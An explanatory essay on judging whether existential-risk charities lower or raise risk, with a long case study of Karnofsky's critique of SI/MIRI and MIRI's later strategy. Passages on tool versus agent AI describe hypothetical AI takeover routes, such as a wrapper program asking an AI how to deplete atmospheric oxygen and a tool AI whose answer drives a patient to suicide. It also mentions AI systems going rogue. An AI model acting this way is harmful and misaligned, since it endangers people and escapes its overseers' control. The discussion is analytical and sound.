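# Does an existential-risk charity's work actually reduce existential risk? How to assess it

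## What the question is, and how it differs from good management and cost-effectiveness

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future potential. The sources of that risk, called hazards, include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Charities work on all of these hazards by doing research, lobbying governments, training people, or passing money on to others. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) covers a network of more than 70 organisations that try to steer donations to where they do the most good. These organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, and by a rough estimate 30% of it went to reducing global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes disasters humanity would survive.

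Whether a charity's work makes an existential catastrophe less likely is a separate question from whether the charity is honest, efficient or well staffed. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), Steven Kaas replied to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that donors should distrust rough estimates of enormous impact. Kaas concluded that competent work on existential risk can still be the best use of a donor's money. But he noted in footnote 4 that particular charities may "fail to pursue activities that actually reduce existential risk", and left that question aside for lack of space.

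The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety charity, paid for the essay. Even so, near the end Kaas tells donors to check that extra money is not "negatively useful", and gives the example of Karnofsky's view that extra money for MIRI was.

### Risk reduction and its sign

Take the probability of an existential catastrophe over some stated period if the charity does not do its work, and subtract the probability if it does:

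risk reduction = P(catastrophe without the work) − P(catastrophe with the work)

The sign of a charity's work is positive if it lowers the risk, negative if it raises the risk, and zero if it has no effect. The changes are usually small, so people measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A charity that reduced the chance of extinction this century from 10% to 9.99% would have removed one basis point. With eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths averted.

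Nobody living through the century could tell that the chance of getting through it had gone from 90% to 90.01%. Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* acknowledges that nobody can test whether an intervention succeeded in preventing an existential catastrophe until the catastrophe happens, so donors have to rely heavily on theory.

The probability in the definition covers all hazards combined. If a campaign lowers the risk from nuclear war by two basis points but raises the risk from pandemics by three, because it draws the same few officials away from biosecurity, it increases total risk by about one basis point. A charity that reports only on nuclear risk would count the campaign as a success.

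"The work" also needs defining. It can mean everything a charity has ever done, one programme, or whatever the next $10,000 would pay for. One of these can reduce risk while another increases it. For example, a group may have done a lot of good with its first project and have nothing left to fund except a risky second one. A historian would care about the whole record, but a donor would care about the effect of the next gift, which is why Kaas speaks of marginal money.

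### Three questions about one charity

A donor can ask whether a charity is well run, whether its work lowers existential risk, and how much it lowers that risk per dollar. Evidence that a charity is well run doesn't answer the other two questions, though it is easy to treat it as if it did. The cases in this table are invented but plausible.

| Effect on the risk | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
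| Lowers it | An audited biosecurity group persuades companies that make DNA to order to screen for pandemic viruses, which they would not otherwise have done. | A nuclear charity has a feuding board and late accounts. Its one engineer gets the military to repair a fault in a missile-warning system. |
| Leaves it unchanged | A think tank delivers every briefing on time and within budget, to officials who had already made up their minds. | An AI safety start-up spends its grant on offices and closes before it finishes an experiment. |
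| Raises it | A frugal, punctual research group publishes a careful account of how to make a virus spread faster, hoping to alert governments. | A laboratory that studies pandemic viruses neglects its safety checks, and a sample escapes. |

Bad management causes the harm in the case of the escaped sample, so how a charity is run can affect the risk. More often, though, management affects how much work a charity gets done, whether that work raises or lowers the risk. The frugal research group is more dangerous than a chaotic one would be because it finishes a paper that raises the risk.

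Cost-effectiveness has the same dependence because it is risk reduction divided by cost. Cost is always positive, so the ratio is positive, zero or negative exactly when the risk reduction is. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and raises the risk by 0.1 basis points, which is 0.01 basis points of harm per million dollars. If a talented new director does the same work for half the money, the harm per dollar doubles. If the director then spends the savings on more of the same work, the total harm doubles too.

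Donors often see the ratio inverted, as dollars per basis point, which makes the problem harder to notice. The figure is undefined for a charity with no effect, because calculating it means dividing by zero. For a harmful charity it is negative, so a spreadsheet sorted from lowest to highest would put that charity at the top.

In practice nobody computes a negative cost per basis point, because most estimates assume a positive effect. Kaas does this openly and, for simplicity, treats each intervention as achieving either the estimated benefit *E* or nothing. If *p* is the chance that the estimate is right, the expected benefit is *p* × *E*, which can never be negative. On an estimate for AI risk research that Kaas quotes, even a *p* of one in 10,000 leaves the research as cost-effective as international aid, counting only the lives of people now alive.

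Adding a third outcome, harm of the same size with probability *q*, changes the expected benefit to (*p* − *q*) × *E*. If *p* is one in 10,000 and *q* is two in 10,000, the charity does net harm on average, and a larger *E* makes the harm larger. Huge stakes can therefore offset heavy doubt about whether an existential-risk charity achieves anything, but not doubt about whether its effect is good or bad. Kaas acknowledges the possibility of harm in the conclusion, warning about negatively useful money, but the model cannot represent it.

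### What ratings and fund evaluations measure

Someone looking these things up will probably start with a rating site. Charity Navigator scores US charities out of 100 and converts the score into stars, with four stars for 90 or more. It describes the bands by how far a charity meets "best practices and industry standards". According to its *Giving with Confidence* (2026), the score has drawn on 49 metrics since spring 2026, under four headings: Accountability & Finance, Impact & Measurement, Leadership & Planning, and Culture & Compensation. Charity Navigator says the data come from tax returns and from what the charities report about themselves.

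The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear, biological and emerging-technology threats, scores 100% on all seven accountability metrics in Charity Navigator's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*. It has financial statements, an audit committee and a policy on keeping records, lists its website on its tax form, puts the tax form on its website, and reports no loans to officers and no material diversion of assets. The B612 Foundation develops tools for mapping the solar system and protecting the Earth from asteroids. In Charity Navigator's *B612 Foundation*, it scores 100% on five of the same metrics and zero on the other two, because it lacks a records policy and does not put its tax form on its website. These scores would be the same even if mapping asteroids were useless or the Nuclear Threat Initiative had accidentally made nuclear war more likely.

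Charity Navigator's other entries are no more helpful for judging whether a charity reduces existential risk. Charity Navigator's *Ploughshares Fund* shows an overall score of 86% for a foundation that finances work against nuclear weapons. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* and *FAR AI, Inc* show no stars for those two AI organisations because the necessary public data are lacking. Charity Navigator requires at least three electronically filed tax returns from the past six years to rate a charity, so a new one gets no stars, whatever its effect on the risk.

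The heading closest to the effects of the work is Impact & Measurement. Charity Navigator's *Impact & Measurement* explains that raters look at whether a charity collects data before and after a programme, whether its leaders review the results, whether it shares unfavourable findings, and how its cost per successful outcome compares with that of similar charities. The metric on unfavourable findings is somewhat useful here because a charity that regularly publishes bad news is more likely to notice if its work does harm, though publishing bad news is not evidence that the work does good.

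Cost per outcome is a separate question from good management, and Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) describes a new tool for calculating it, which opened as a pilot for the first 500 participants. The charity picks a template for its cause, describes how its programme leads to success, and labels the figure for each outcome as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. The scoring strongly favours estimates and measurements over guesses. The tool then uses the programme's budget to calculate the cost per outcome. Reporting is voluntary. According to NonProfit PRO's *Charity Navigator Announces First Key Ratings Updates Since 2020*, the tool now accepts advocacy and policy work, which is much of what existential-risk charities do.

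The tool gives such a charity an incentive to focus on what it can measure instead of on extinction risk. Nobody can directly measure a fall in the probability of extinction, so the honest label for that outcome will often be "guess", and guesses score badly. The number of officials trained or laboratories inspected scores well, but these are intermediate outcomes, observable changes that lie somewhere between the activity and the risk. A low cost for each one helps only if more of them means less risk. If the training gives officials false confidence, a lower cost per official means more harm for the same money.

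Charity Navigator assesses whether a charity is well run. It has only recently begun to assess cost per outcome, but the charity chooses the outcome, and the cost has no fixed relation to existential risk. Charity Navigator does not try to establish whether the work lowers that risk. Before the 2026 overhaul, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With 200,000 Nonprofits Rated, the New Charity Navigator Aims High, Falls Short* reported that the vast majority of groups had ratings based solely on financial and governance data. Of 26 four-star charities that Charity Navigator promoted after the Hawaii wildfires, only four had been evaluated for impact.

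Giving What We Can, which helps people give effectively, gets closer to this question. In this field it evaluates funds, which choose charities on donors' behalf. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) examined the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Townsend looked at whether Longview had explained how each grant was supposed to lower the risk, whether someone else would have paid for the project anyway, what the downsides were, and what outside experts thought. All of these bear on whether the work lowers or raises the risk.

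The evaluation had limited evidence for answering these questions. For one technical grant, Townsend could follow the reasoning and looked for significant gaps without finding any, but he had to take most of the key premises on trust from Longview and its advisers. For an older grant there were results to check, and the recipient had done at least as well as Longview's forecasts implied. Those forecasts were of key metrics for the organisation, so they too were about intermediate outcomes. The evaluation allowed about ten researcher-days per organisation, much of which went on planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can had also started the fund itself the year before. The report acknowledges these limits and a more basic difficulty, which is that experts in the field "often disagree on whether a grant is positive or negative".

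It concluded that Longview's grants seemed plausibly highly cost-effective and that no clearly better option was known. A grant can't be highly cost-effective unless it lowers existential risk, so the verdict implies that the grants plausibly lower the risk rather than raise it. But the verdict is an opinion about the quality of Longview's reasoning, based mostly on reading it.

That evaluation no longer has a fund to apply to. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), both of the catastrophic-risk funds it relied on are closing. It approached eight possible replacements and found one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, with results planned for December 2026. Giving What We Can asks whether each candidate is among the most cost-effective places to give in its cause area, and says the answer can be no. A "no" would not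 show whether the fund does good or harm, since a fund can fail that test by doing a little good at great expense or by doing harm.

Moore counts Founders Pledge, which advises donors, as the only impact-focused charity evaluator covering pandemics or AI risks. Several grantmakers in those areas form their own views, but a grantmaker judging its own grants is in much the same position as a charity judging its own programmes.

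### What an asteroid survey changes

The definition of risk reduction is harder to apply than it looks. Asteroids are a good test case because the numbers are unusually clear. Kaas starts from an estimate that impacts as large as the one involved in the dinosaurs' extinction happen about once in a hundred million years. If every impact of that size would kill everyone, and smaller ones would not, the risk of extinction is about one in a million per century, or a hundredth of a basis point. Surveys costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact of that size. Kaas credits them with removing the whole century's risk, at a cost of $10 billion per basis point, or about $10,000 per expected life saved.

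But the survey did not change any asteroid's path. If no large asteroid was heading for Earth, none would have hit it even if nobody had looked. It therefore seems odd to say that the survey saved 10,000 expected lives by showing that nobody was in danger.

The one-in-a-million figure described what astronomers knew about the risk of an impact. The orbit of a large asteroid is close to fixed over a century, so the physical chance of impact was always nearly zero or nearly one. The probabilities people quote for pandemics or AI also describe what we know, though they rest on worse data. The objection that the survey lowered only our estimate of the risk, and not the risk itself, is therefore partly right. But if "the risk" can only mean a physical fact, there is almost nothing left for a charity to reduce.

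A better response keeps the probabilities and looks at what would happen next. Before the survey, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a large asteroid is coming. If it is, the survey has some chance *f* of finding it early enough, and the warning has some chance *d* of leading to a successful deflection. Assuming that nobody else would have spotted it in time, the risk reduction is

one in a million × *f* × *d*

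If deflection is impossible and no other response would help, *d* is zero and so is the risk reduction, however good the telescopes. With *f* at one and *d* at one half, the survey reduces risk by 0.005 basis points, and the cost doubles to $20 billion per basis point. Kaas's calculation in effect sets both to one. A footnote includes the cost of deflection, calculating that a $100 trillion deflection, at odds of one in a million, would add only another $100 million to the expected cost. It does not include the chance that deflection would fail however much was spent.

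Once the survey has found that no large asteroid is imminent, the probability of such an impact, given what we now know, is close to zero with or without the survey, so the risk reduction calculated today is about nil. The survey can still have been a sensible decision, just as it is sensible to buy a smoke alarm for a house that never catches fire. Someone deciding whether to pay for a survey has different evidence from someone looking back at what it changed, so they can get different numbers without either being wrong.

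From here on, risk reduction means the difference between two probabilities, one with the work and one without it, both based on the best evidence available at the time of the assessment. The surprising result of the 10,000 lives comes from breaking this rule by comparing the probability before the survey with the probability afterwards, when the answer was known. The evidence must be the best available because a charity that published a reassuring but false report might lower the public's estimate of a danger without reducing the risk.

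Comparing the estimated risk before and after can even make a reduction look like an increase. Suppose the survey had found an asteroid on a collision course, and a deflection mission had a one in two chance of working. The estimated chance of extinction would have risen from one in a million to one in two, and anyone tracking the estimate would conclude that the survey had made extinction far more likely. But without the survey, no one would have tried to deflect the asteroid, and it would have killed everyone. On the same evidence, the survey would therefore have cut the risk from near certainty to one in two, a reduction of about 5,000 basis points.

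## Writing out the steps from the activity to a lower risk

A hypothetical charity might state its mission as protecting humanity from engineered pandemics. A donor can't test that statement because it names only a hazard and a goal. The donor first needs the causal chain, the steps by which the charity expects its activity to lower the risk. Funders call the written version a theory of change.

A usable chain names the hazard, the route from the hazard to catastrophe, the actor who has to behave differently, and the step at which the charity intervenes. Suppose the charity writes software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. The hazard is an engineered pandemic. The route is that someone orders DNA from a company, uses it to make a virus and releases it, and humanity never recovers from the outbreak. The actors are the DNA companies, which have to refuse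 dangerous orders. The charity intervenes at the ordering step by giving the companies software to identify those orders.

Writing out the steps shows that the software only helps against people who buy DNA from a company that uses it. It does nothing to stop a government laboratory that makes its own DNA. If the greatest danger comes from government laboratories, the charity could do everything it promises and barely reduce the risk.

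A link in the chain is testable if someone can predict what they will see by a certain date if the link holds, and what they will see if it doesn't. To test whether the software works, an outside laboratory could submit 1,000 orders with 50 dangerous ones hidden among them, then count how many of the dangerous orders the software catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. To test adoption, the donor could name the companies that matter and check in two years whether they run the software on every order. Counting the companies that attended the charity's webinar would not test adoption, because companies that don't intend to use the software might attend too.

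It is harder to test whether screening affects the dangerous route, because there is no record of past extinctions to study. The donor could partly test this by paying a team to play the attacker and try to buy a harmless stand-in sequence without any company screening the order. If the team succeeds within a week, this link is weak.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century is 2%, and that it would fall to 1.9% if every link held. That is a fall of 10 basis points. The donor gives the software a 0.5 chance of working, the main providers a 0.3 chance of adopting it, and screening a 0.2 chance of bearing on the dangerous route. The expected risk reduction is then

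0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 basis points = 0.03 × 10 basis points = 0.3 basis points

That is 240,000 expected deaths averted, assuming nobody else would have supplied similar software. An evaluator might also apply a Bayesian adjustment, which moves such a rough estimate towards the usual figure for charities.

The calculation helps a donor decide what to test. Proof that the software works would at most double the estimate, by raising the 0.5 to 1. If the hired attackers found an easy way round screening, the 0.2 might drop to 0.02, which would cut the estimate by 90%. The charity will probably want to test its software because it knows how to do that, but the donor may learn more from the attackers' results.

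Each probability is conditional on the links before it, so the 0.3 is the chance that providers adopt the software *if it works*. If the chance that they adopt software that doesn't work is only 0.02, the overall chance of adoption is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.16. A forecaster asked only "Will the main providers adopt this?" should answer 0.16. If the donor puts that number into the chain, it double-counts the chance that the software fails, and the result drops to 0.16 basis points, about half of what it should be.

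The 0.2 is conditional too. Once the main providers screen their orders, an attacker has a reason to buy elsewhere, so the donor can't just use the share of dangerous buyers who go to the main providers today.

Leaving links out makes a charity look more effective than it is. The chain above assumes that someone at each company will follow up the software's warnings, and that the charity will keep its list of sequences up to date for decades. If the probabilities of these are 0.5 and 0.6, the estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.09 basis points.

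Splitting one link into many has the opposite effect. Adoption could become five steps: a provider hears of the software, tries it, gets legal approval, budgets for it and installs it. Giving each step a reasonable-sounding chance of 0.7 produces 0.17 for the whole link instead of 0.3. This wrongly treats the steps as independent, since a company that has tried the software, got legal approval and budgeted for it will almost certainly install it. Chances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would be more sensible, and they multiply to 0.3. A quick check is to estimate the whole link directly as well, because if the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong.

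A single chain can also miss other ways for the work to succeed. Providers might ignore the software while a regulator writes its test into a rule. In November 2026, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that the United States now had a national policy for screening nucleic acids such as DNA. A policy like that makes companies more likely to screen, but it also makes it harder to credit the result to one charity's software.

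Like Kaas's model, this calculation can't give a negative result, so an evaluator who suspects the work does harm has to assess that separately.

### Karnofsky's assessment of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky did ask about harm in his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate SI, which became MIRI the following year. The post is the fullest public attempt to follow one existential-risk charity's reasoning from its activities to the risk. In separate parts, Karnofsky also assesses whether SI had a well-argued case that its work was beneficial and whether it was an organisation to bet on.

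Karnofsky first wrote out SI's reasoning as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a formal statement of what it tries to maximise, and people will be unable to stop it. Unless its builders take great care, that function will conflict with what humans want and the AGI will wipe out humanity. SI therefore wanted to develop "Friendliness theory", which would show how to specify a safe function, and then either build the AGI itself or give the theory to whoever did.

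Karnofsky had three main objections. One was that an AGI built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Suppose SI built one, had a formal argument for its safety that it thought airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check that argument. If SI then switched the machine on, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at over 90%. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers prove a design secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security wrongly. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the problem, because the programmers' values could be catastrophic in some unforeseen way, or the machine could have a flawed picture of the world. He believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that SI would have no chance to test this one.

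Karnofsky also objected that SI had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He thought that an AGI could run as a tool, as nearly all software already does, and that this would be much safer. He argued that a tool AGI could even help researchers work out how to make a safe agent, which would make SI's earlier theory pointless. He gave no probability for any of these claims.

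The remaining objection was that SI's scenario depended on too many specific things happening. Specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or AI might become safer as it became more capable, since programmers tend to call software intelligent when it does what they want. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

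These two figures still leave room for a large benefit. If an AGI would be certain to cause a catastrophe without the theory, and the theory cut the chance to just over 90%, the risk would fall by nearly 10 percentage points. Multiplying that by the nearly 10% chance that the theory is relevant gives an upper limit of about one percentage point, or 100 basis points, which is more than 300 times the estimate for the DNA charity. The real figure would be far lower, because SI also had to finish the theory and get someone to use it, but doubts of this sort only reduce the benefit.

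If the tool objection is right, SI's work could increase the risk, because it should be compared with a future in which developers build tools. If those tools would have, say, a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, then persuading developers to build a Friendly agent with a 90% chance of causing one makes catastrophe much more likely. Karnofsky concluded that SI's work was far more likely to have no effect than to have one, and that any effect would be to raise the risk of extinction.

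He did not consider this a tight case. He wrote that SI's arguments were too vague to rebut properly, and that there were many possible replies to his objections, with no way to tell which SI would defend. He would have found SI's case strong if the only doubts had been common ones about how soon AGI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people.

### Which complaints were about management

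In 2009 thieves took $118,803 from SI, about a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year. Karnofsky called the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls. It is a good reason to worry about giving SI money, but it doesn't show whether Friendliness theory is vital or useless.

He also considered SI's endorsements in deciding whether to bet on it, because he thought an organisation making such enormous claims should have attracted more impressive supporters if it argued well. People had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement from either agreeing with SI's specific views, and he suspected from watching them speak that they disagreed. He also saw little to justify SI's apparent belief that its people were unusually rational.

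Some complaints under that heading do bear on the causal chain. Karnofsky noted that SI's staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training and little on AI or Friendliness theory, so the work donors paid for might not even reach the first step in the chain. He also found hardly any goals for judging SI, apart from basic or vague ones such as designing a new website and publishing more papers. This matters because a group has trouble noticing that its theory is wrong if it never sets itself a test it could fail.

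He said he weighed the organisation so heavily because SI was not repeating something that had worked elsewhere, so donors had to rely on the judgement of its people. Relying on their judgement is reasonable for predicting whether SI would finish its theory, but it can't show whether the theory would make AI safer.

### How SI replied

Luke Muehlhauser, then SI's executive director, had read a draft and told Karnofsky that most of his complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. In his published reply, Muehlhauser said that two former employees had committed the theft, that SI had won judgments for the full amount, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He admitted that SI hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because it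 lacked the few million dollars a year and the pool of exceptional mathematicians that a research team would need.

Muehlhauser agreed that building a Friendly AGI safely was extremely hard and might be impossible. But he argued that if someone was going to build an AGI anyway, not trying to make it safe was worse. In his view, Karnofsky's objection therefore showed only that the theory might do limited good, unless there was a safer alternative such as tools. He thought tools would not remove the danger, because even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

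Muehlhauser also denied that SI's case needed a long list of specific events. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that people can do things now to improve the odds. None of this, he said, requires a sudden jump in intelligence or one particular design of AI. SI wanted a team of experts who would work out which research was likely to stay relevant, so a change in technology would give them new work instead of making them useless. In terms of the DNA example, he was saying that Karnofsky had followed only one of several chains.

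Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded SI and was its best-known researcher, replied to the argument about tools. He argued that an instruction like "Just show the user a plan," which sounds safe in English, still has to be turned into mathematics. The program must model the user, predict how the user will react to each possible explanation and choose one by some criterion, and each of these steps can go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no treatment cost. The machine only reported information, but by a bad enough criterion its answer was perfect.

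Yudkowsky added that people often couldn't check the advice. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, its users may have to take the claim on trust. He thought that building a safe tool would need nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, so SI's work would not be wasted either way. He also disputed that most software waits for permission. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without anyone's approval, and the software that requests approval is just the part people see. On the 90% figure, he asked how Karnofsky could be so sure in advance of what 100 brilliant people would miss, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

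These replies seriously weaken the idea that tools are simply safe, but they do less to show that SI was lowering the risk. Karnofsky answered that the broader SI made its mission, the more impressive it had to be, because donors would have fewer specific results to hold it to. That seems right. Donors can check whether a charity has produced a proof it promised, but if it promises expertise in whatever turns out to matter, they have to find something else to test. Karnofsky also pointed out that his worry about SI's approach didn't depend on tools, since other people might find safer approaches that nobody had yet thought of.

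### Karnofsky changes his mind about the hazard

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, and considered AI risk an outstanding cause for donors. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had misread SI's lack of endorsements. He had assumed that computer scientists with relevant expertise must know of strong arguments against SI and weren't bothering to make them. His best guess had been that those arguments concerned tools and agents.

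Then he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 with a message much like SI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem. Karnofsky didn't see any AI researcher use his tool argument. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from experts' silence.

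In 2012 he listed the complaint about endorsements as evidence about SI's general competence, but privately he also took it as a strong hint that SI's arguments were wrong.

He mainly changed his mind about the hazard, though. AI can be a serious danger even if a particular charity's theory does nothing to reduce it. In its document, Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with better operations, which answers part of the management complaint, but does not say that Friendliness theory had turned out to work. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI, giving $4.38 million in 2020 according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). A grant of that size shows that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI was worth funding despite the uncertainty, which is weaker evidence than a tested link between MIRI's work and lower risk.

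Karnofsky once thought that doing good required feedback loops, which means trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. By 2016 he thought careful reasoning could sometimes succeed without them, but he still considered them very valuable and thought many people in effective altruism gave them too little weight.

### Tools and agents now

The tool idea came out of an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported SI. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn thought this kind of safety would not last, because someone only had to connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the machine for what to do and then did it. His example was a program that queries the machine for which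 messages to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Tallinn's description is close to how people build AI agents today. A language model by itself only produces text, so a developer writes an ordinary program that runs the text as commands, gives the model the results and asks for the next step. People found this easy and tempting. AI agents now write and run software for hours at a time, and in November 2026 thezvi reported that agentic commerce, in which agents shop and trade for people, was rising rapidly. Companies also train their models specifically to act. Karnofsky had partly anticipated this by 2016, when he wrote for Open Philanthropy that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make agents easier to build than tools.

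He was right that useful tools could come first. ChatGPT was a question-answering program when OpenAI released it in 2022, and systems like it gave safety researchers something to experiment on, which nobody had in 2012. But he also expected that people would be able to see how tools reached their conclusions, and modern models are very hard to interpret. The tool stage was also short, and it made agents easier to build.

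According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, now wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work on specialised uses, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Like Karnofsky in 2012, Soares thinks there is a safer sort of AI to build instead, but they disagree about what belongs in that category. Soares accepts self-driving cars because their abilities are narrow, even though they act on their own, whereas Karnofsky hoped nobody would connect a map program to a car.

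Of Karnofsky's three objections, the tool objection was therefore the weakest as a forecast, and it was also the main support for his claim that SI would raise the risk. SI never built an AGI, and companies had such strong commercial reasons to build agents that it is hard to believe they needed SI's encouragement. His argument for harm therefore fails, though SI could have done harm in some other way.

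### What MIRI says about its own research

MIRI now believes that any success with its first chain of steps would have raised the risk. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. MIRI (2024) recounts in a strategy update that Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and the charity turned to making AI safe around 2003.

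After Karnofsky's assessment, MIRI worked on the mathematical foundations of the problem from 2013 and added a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 MIRI published Soares's statement that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed.

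These explanations place the failure at different links. Another team could try again if the execution was bad, but would be wasting its time if the theory was flawed. After three years of work, MIRI still did not know which it was. Outsiders had even less evidence, because MIRI kept most of this research private by default for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave a personal opinion that the research push that ended around then had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee rated the earlier mathematical work much more highly, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents reason. That is a real intermediate outcome, but showing that the discussions led anyone to build a safer AI would take further evidence.

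Two of Karnofsky's objections look better in this light. He expected a theory written in advance to be irrelevant by the time it was needed, and developers built today's leading AI systems by training them on huge amounts of text and then adjusting their behaviour, not by writing out a Friendly utility function. But his figure of over 90% also covered the problem the theory was meant to solve, and he was wrong to think that the distinction between safe and unsafe goals would probably stop mattering. Companies do train models to be helpful as they make them more capable, but in autumn 2026 MIRI could point to a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue.

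Nobody has tested Karnofsky's claim that a carefully checked Friendly AGI would still probably be catastrophic, but the people he was arguing with have moved towards his position. In 2012 Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that 100 of the best minds would fail. In 2024 MIRI reported that he and Soares both believed humanity should not attempt the technical problem at its current level of intelligence, and should find ways to make people smarter first. This is a striking concession to Karnofsky's doubts about what even the best human team could do, though not a complete reversal, since Yudkowsky never thought the problem was easy and has always worried about the lack of time.

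The overall verdict of "probably no effect" has held up fairly well for the theory itself. In 2024, MIRI said that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI's description of itself now includes the sentence "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". A charity that fails to prevent an emergency may still have had some effect, however, because it can lower a very high risk a little and leave it very high.

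The verdict also gave too little weight to SI's other activity, telling people about the problem. In his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn called this SI's most important contribution by far, though he would have preferred it to build safety tools. Karnofsky first heard of AI risk from people who pointed him to Yudkowsky's ideas, and he later directed money to it. An assessment of SI needed one chain of steps for the theory and another for the outreach, because one could fail while the other succeeded or even did harm.

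### MIRI's new chain

In 2023, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) set out a chain with every element of the DNA example. The hazard is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The route is that companies race to build it with present techniques and lose control of it. To prevent this, governments have to agree to stop the race. MIRI tries to bring this about by alarming the public, briefing policymakers and drafting the agreement.

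*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, already provides a draft agreement, which proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses available. Each later step in the chain has less evidence behind it than the one before.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who hear the argument take the danger more seriously | A before-and-after survey at a talk by Soares; a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares; millions of views of their interviews |
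| Policymakers change their minds | Some members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking |
| Those policymakers get their governments to act | MIRI said in late 2025 that this remained to be seen |
| The main AI powers agree to a halt | A draft agreement, and a MIRI memo of October 2026 collecting signs of Chinese willingness to engage |
| The halt lasts until someone knows how to make superintelligence safe | None yet |

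The survey mentioned in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) is a proper test of its link, because the audience's views might not have changed. But the audience at a Harvard book talk is likely to be receptive, and a change in opinion may not lead to a change in law. The members of Congress are better evidence because they can vote, though politicians often praise books out of politeness. MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and it planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

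MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the charity raised about $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, and that later gifts helped it roughly triple its reserves. The money makes it more likely that MIRI can carry out its plan, but it isn't evidence of whether the plan will work.

MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, and said that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research, and that influencing decision-makers inside AI companies was more likely to work in the next few years than hoping for substantial regulation. They disagree about which actor has to behave differently, and the answer affects nearly every other step in the chain.

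The employee who commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* defended trying many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, and warned against funding only those with a short, easily explained chain of steps to a lower risk. This concern has some merit, because an existential-risk charity that took on only what it could easily prove might never do anything that affects the risk. But a long chain can be written down as easily as a short one, and a donor can then see which steps are guesses.

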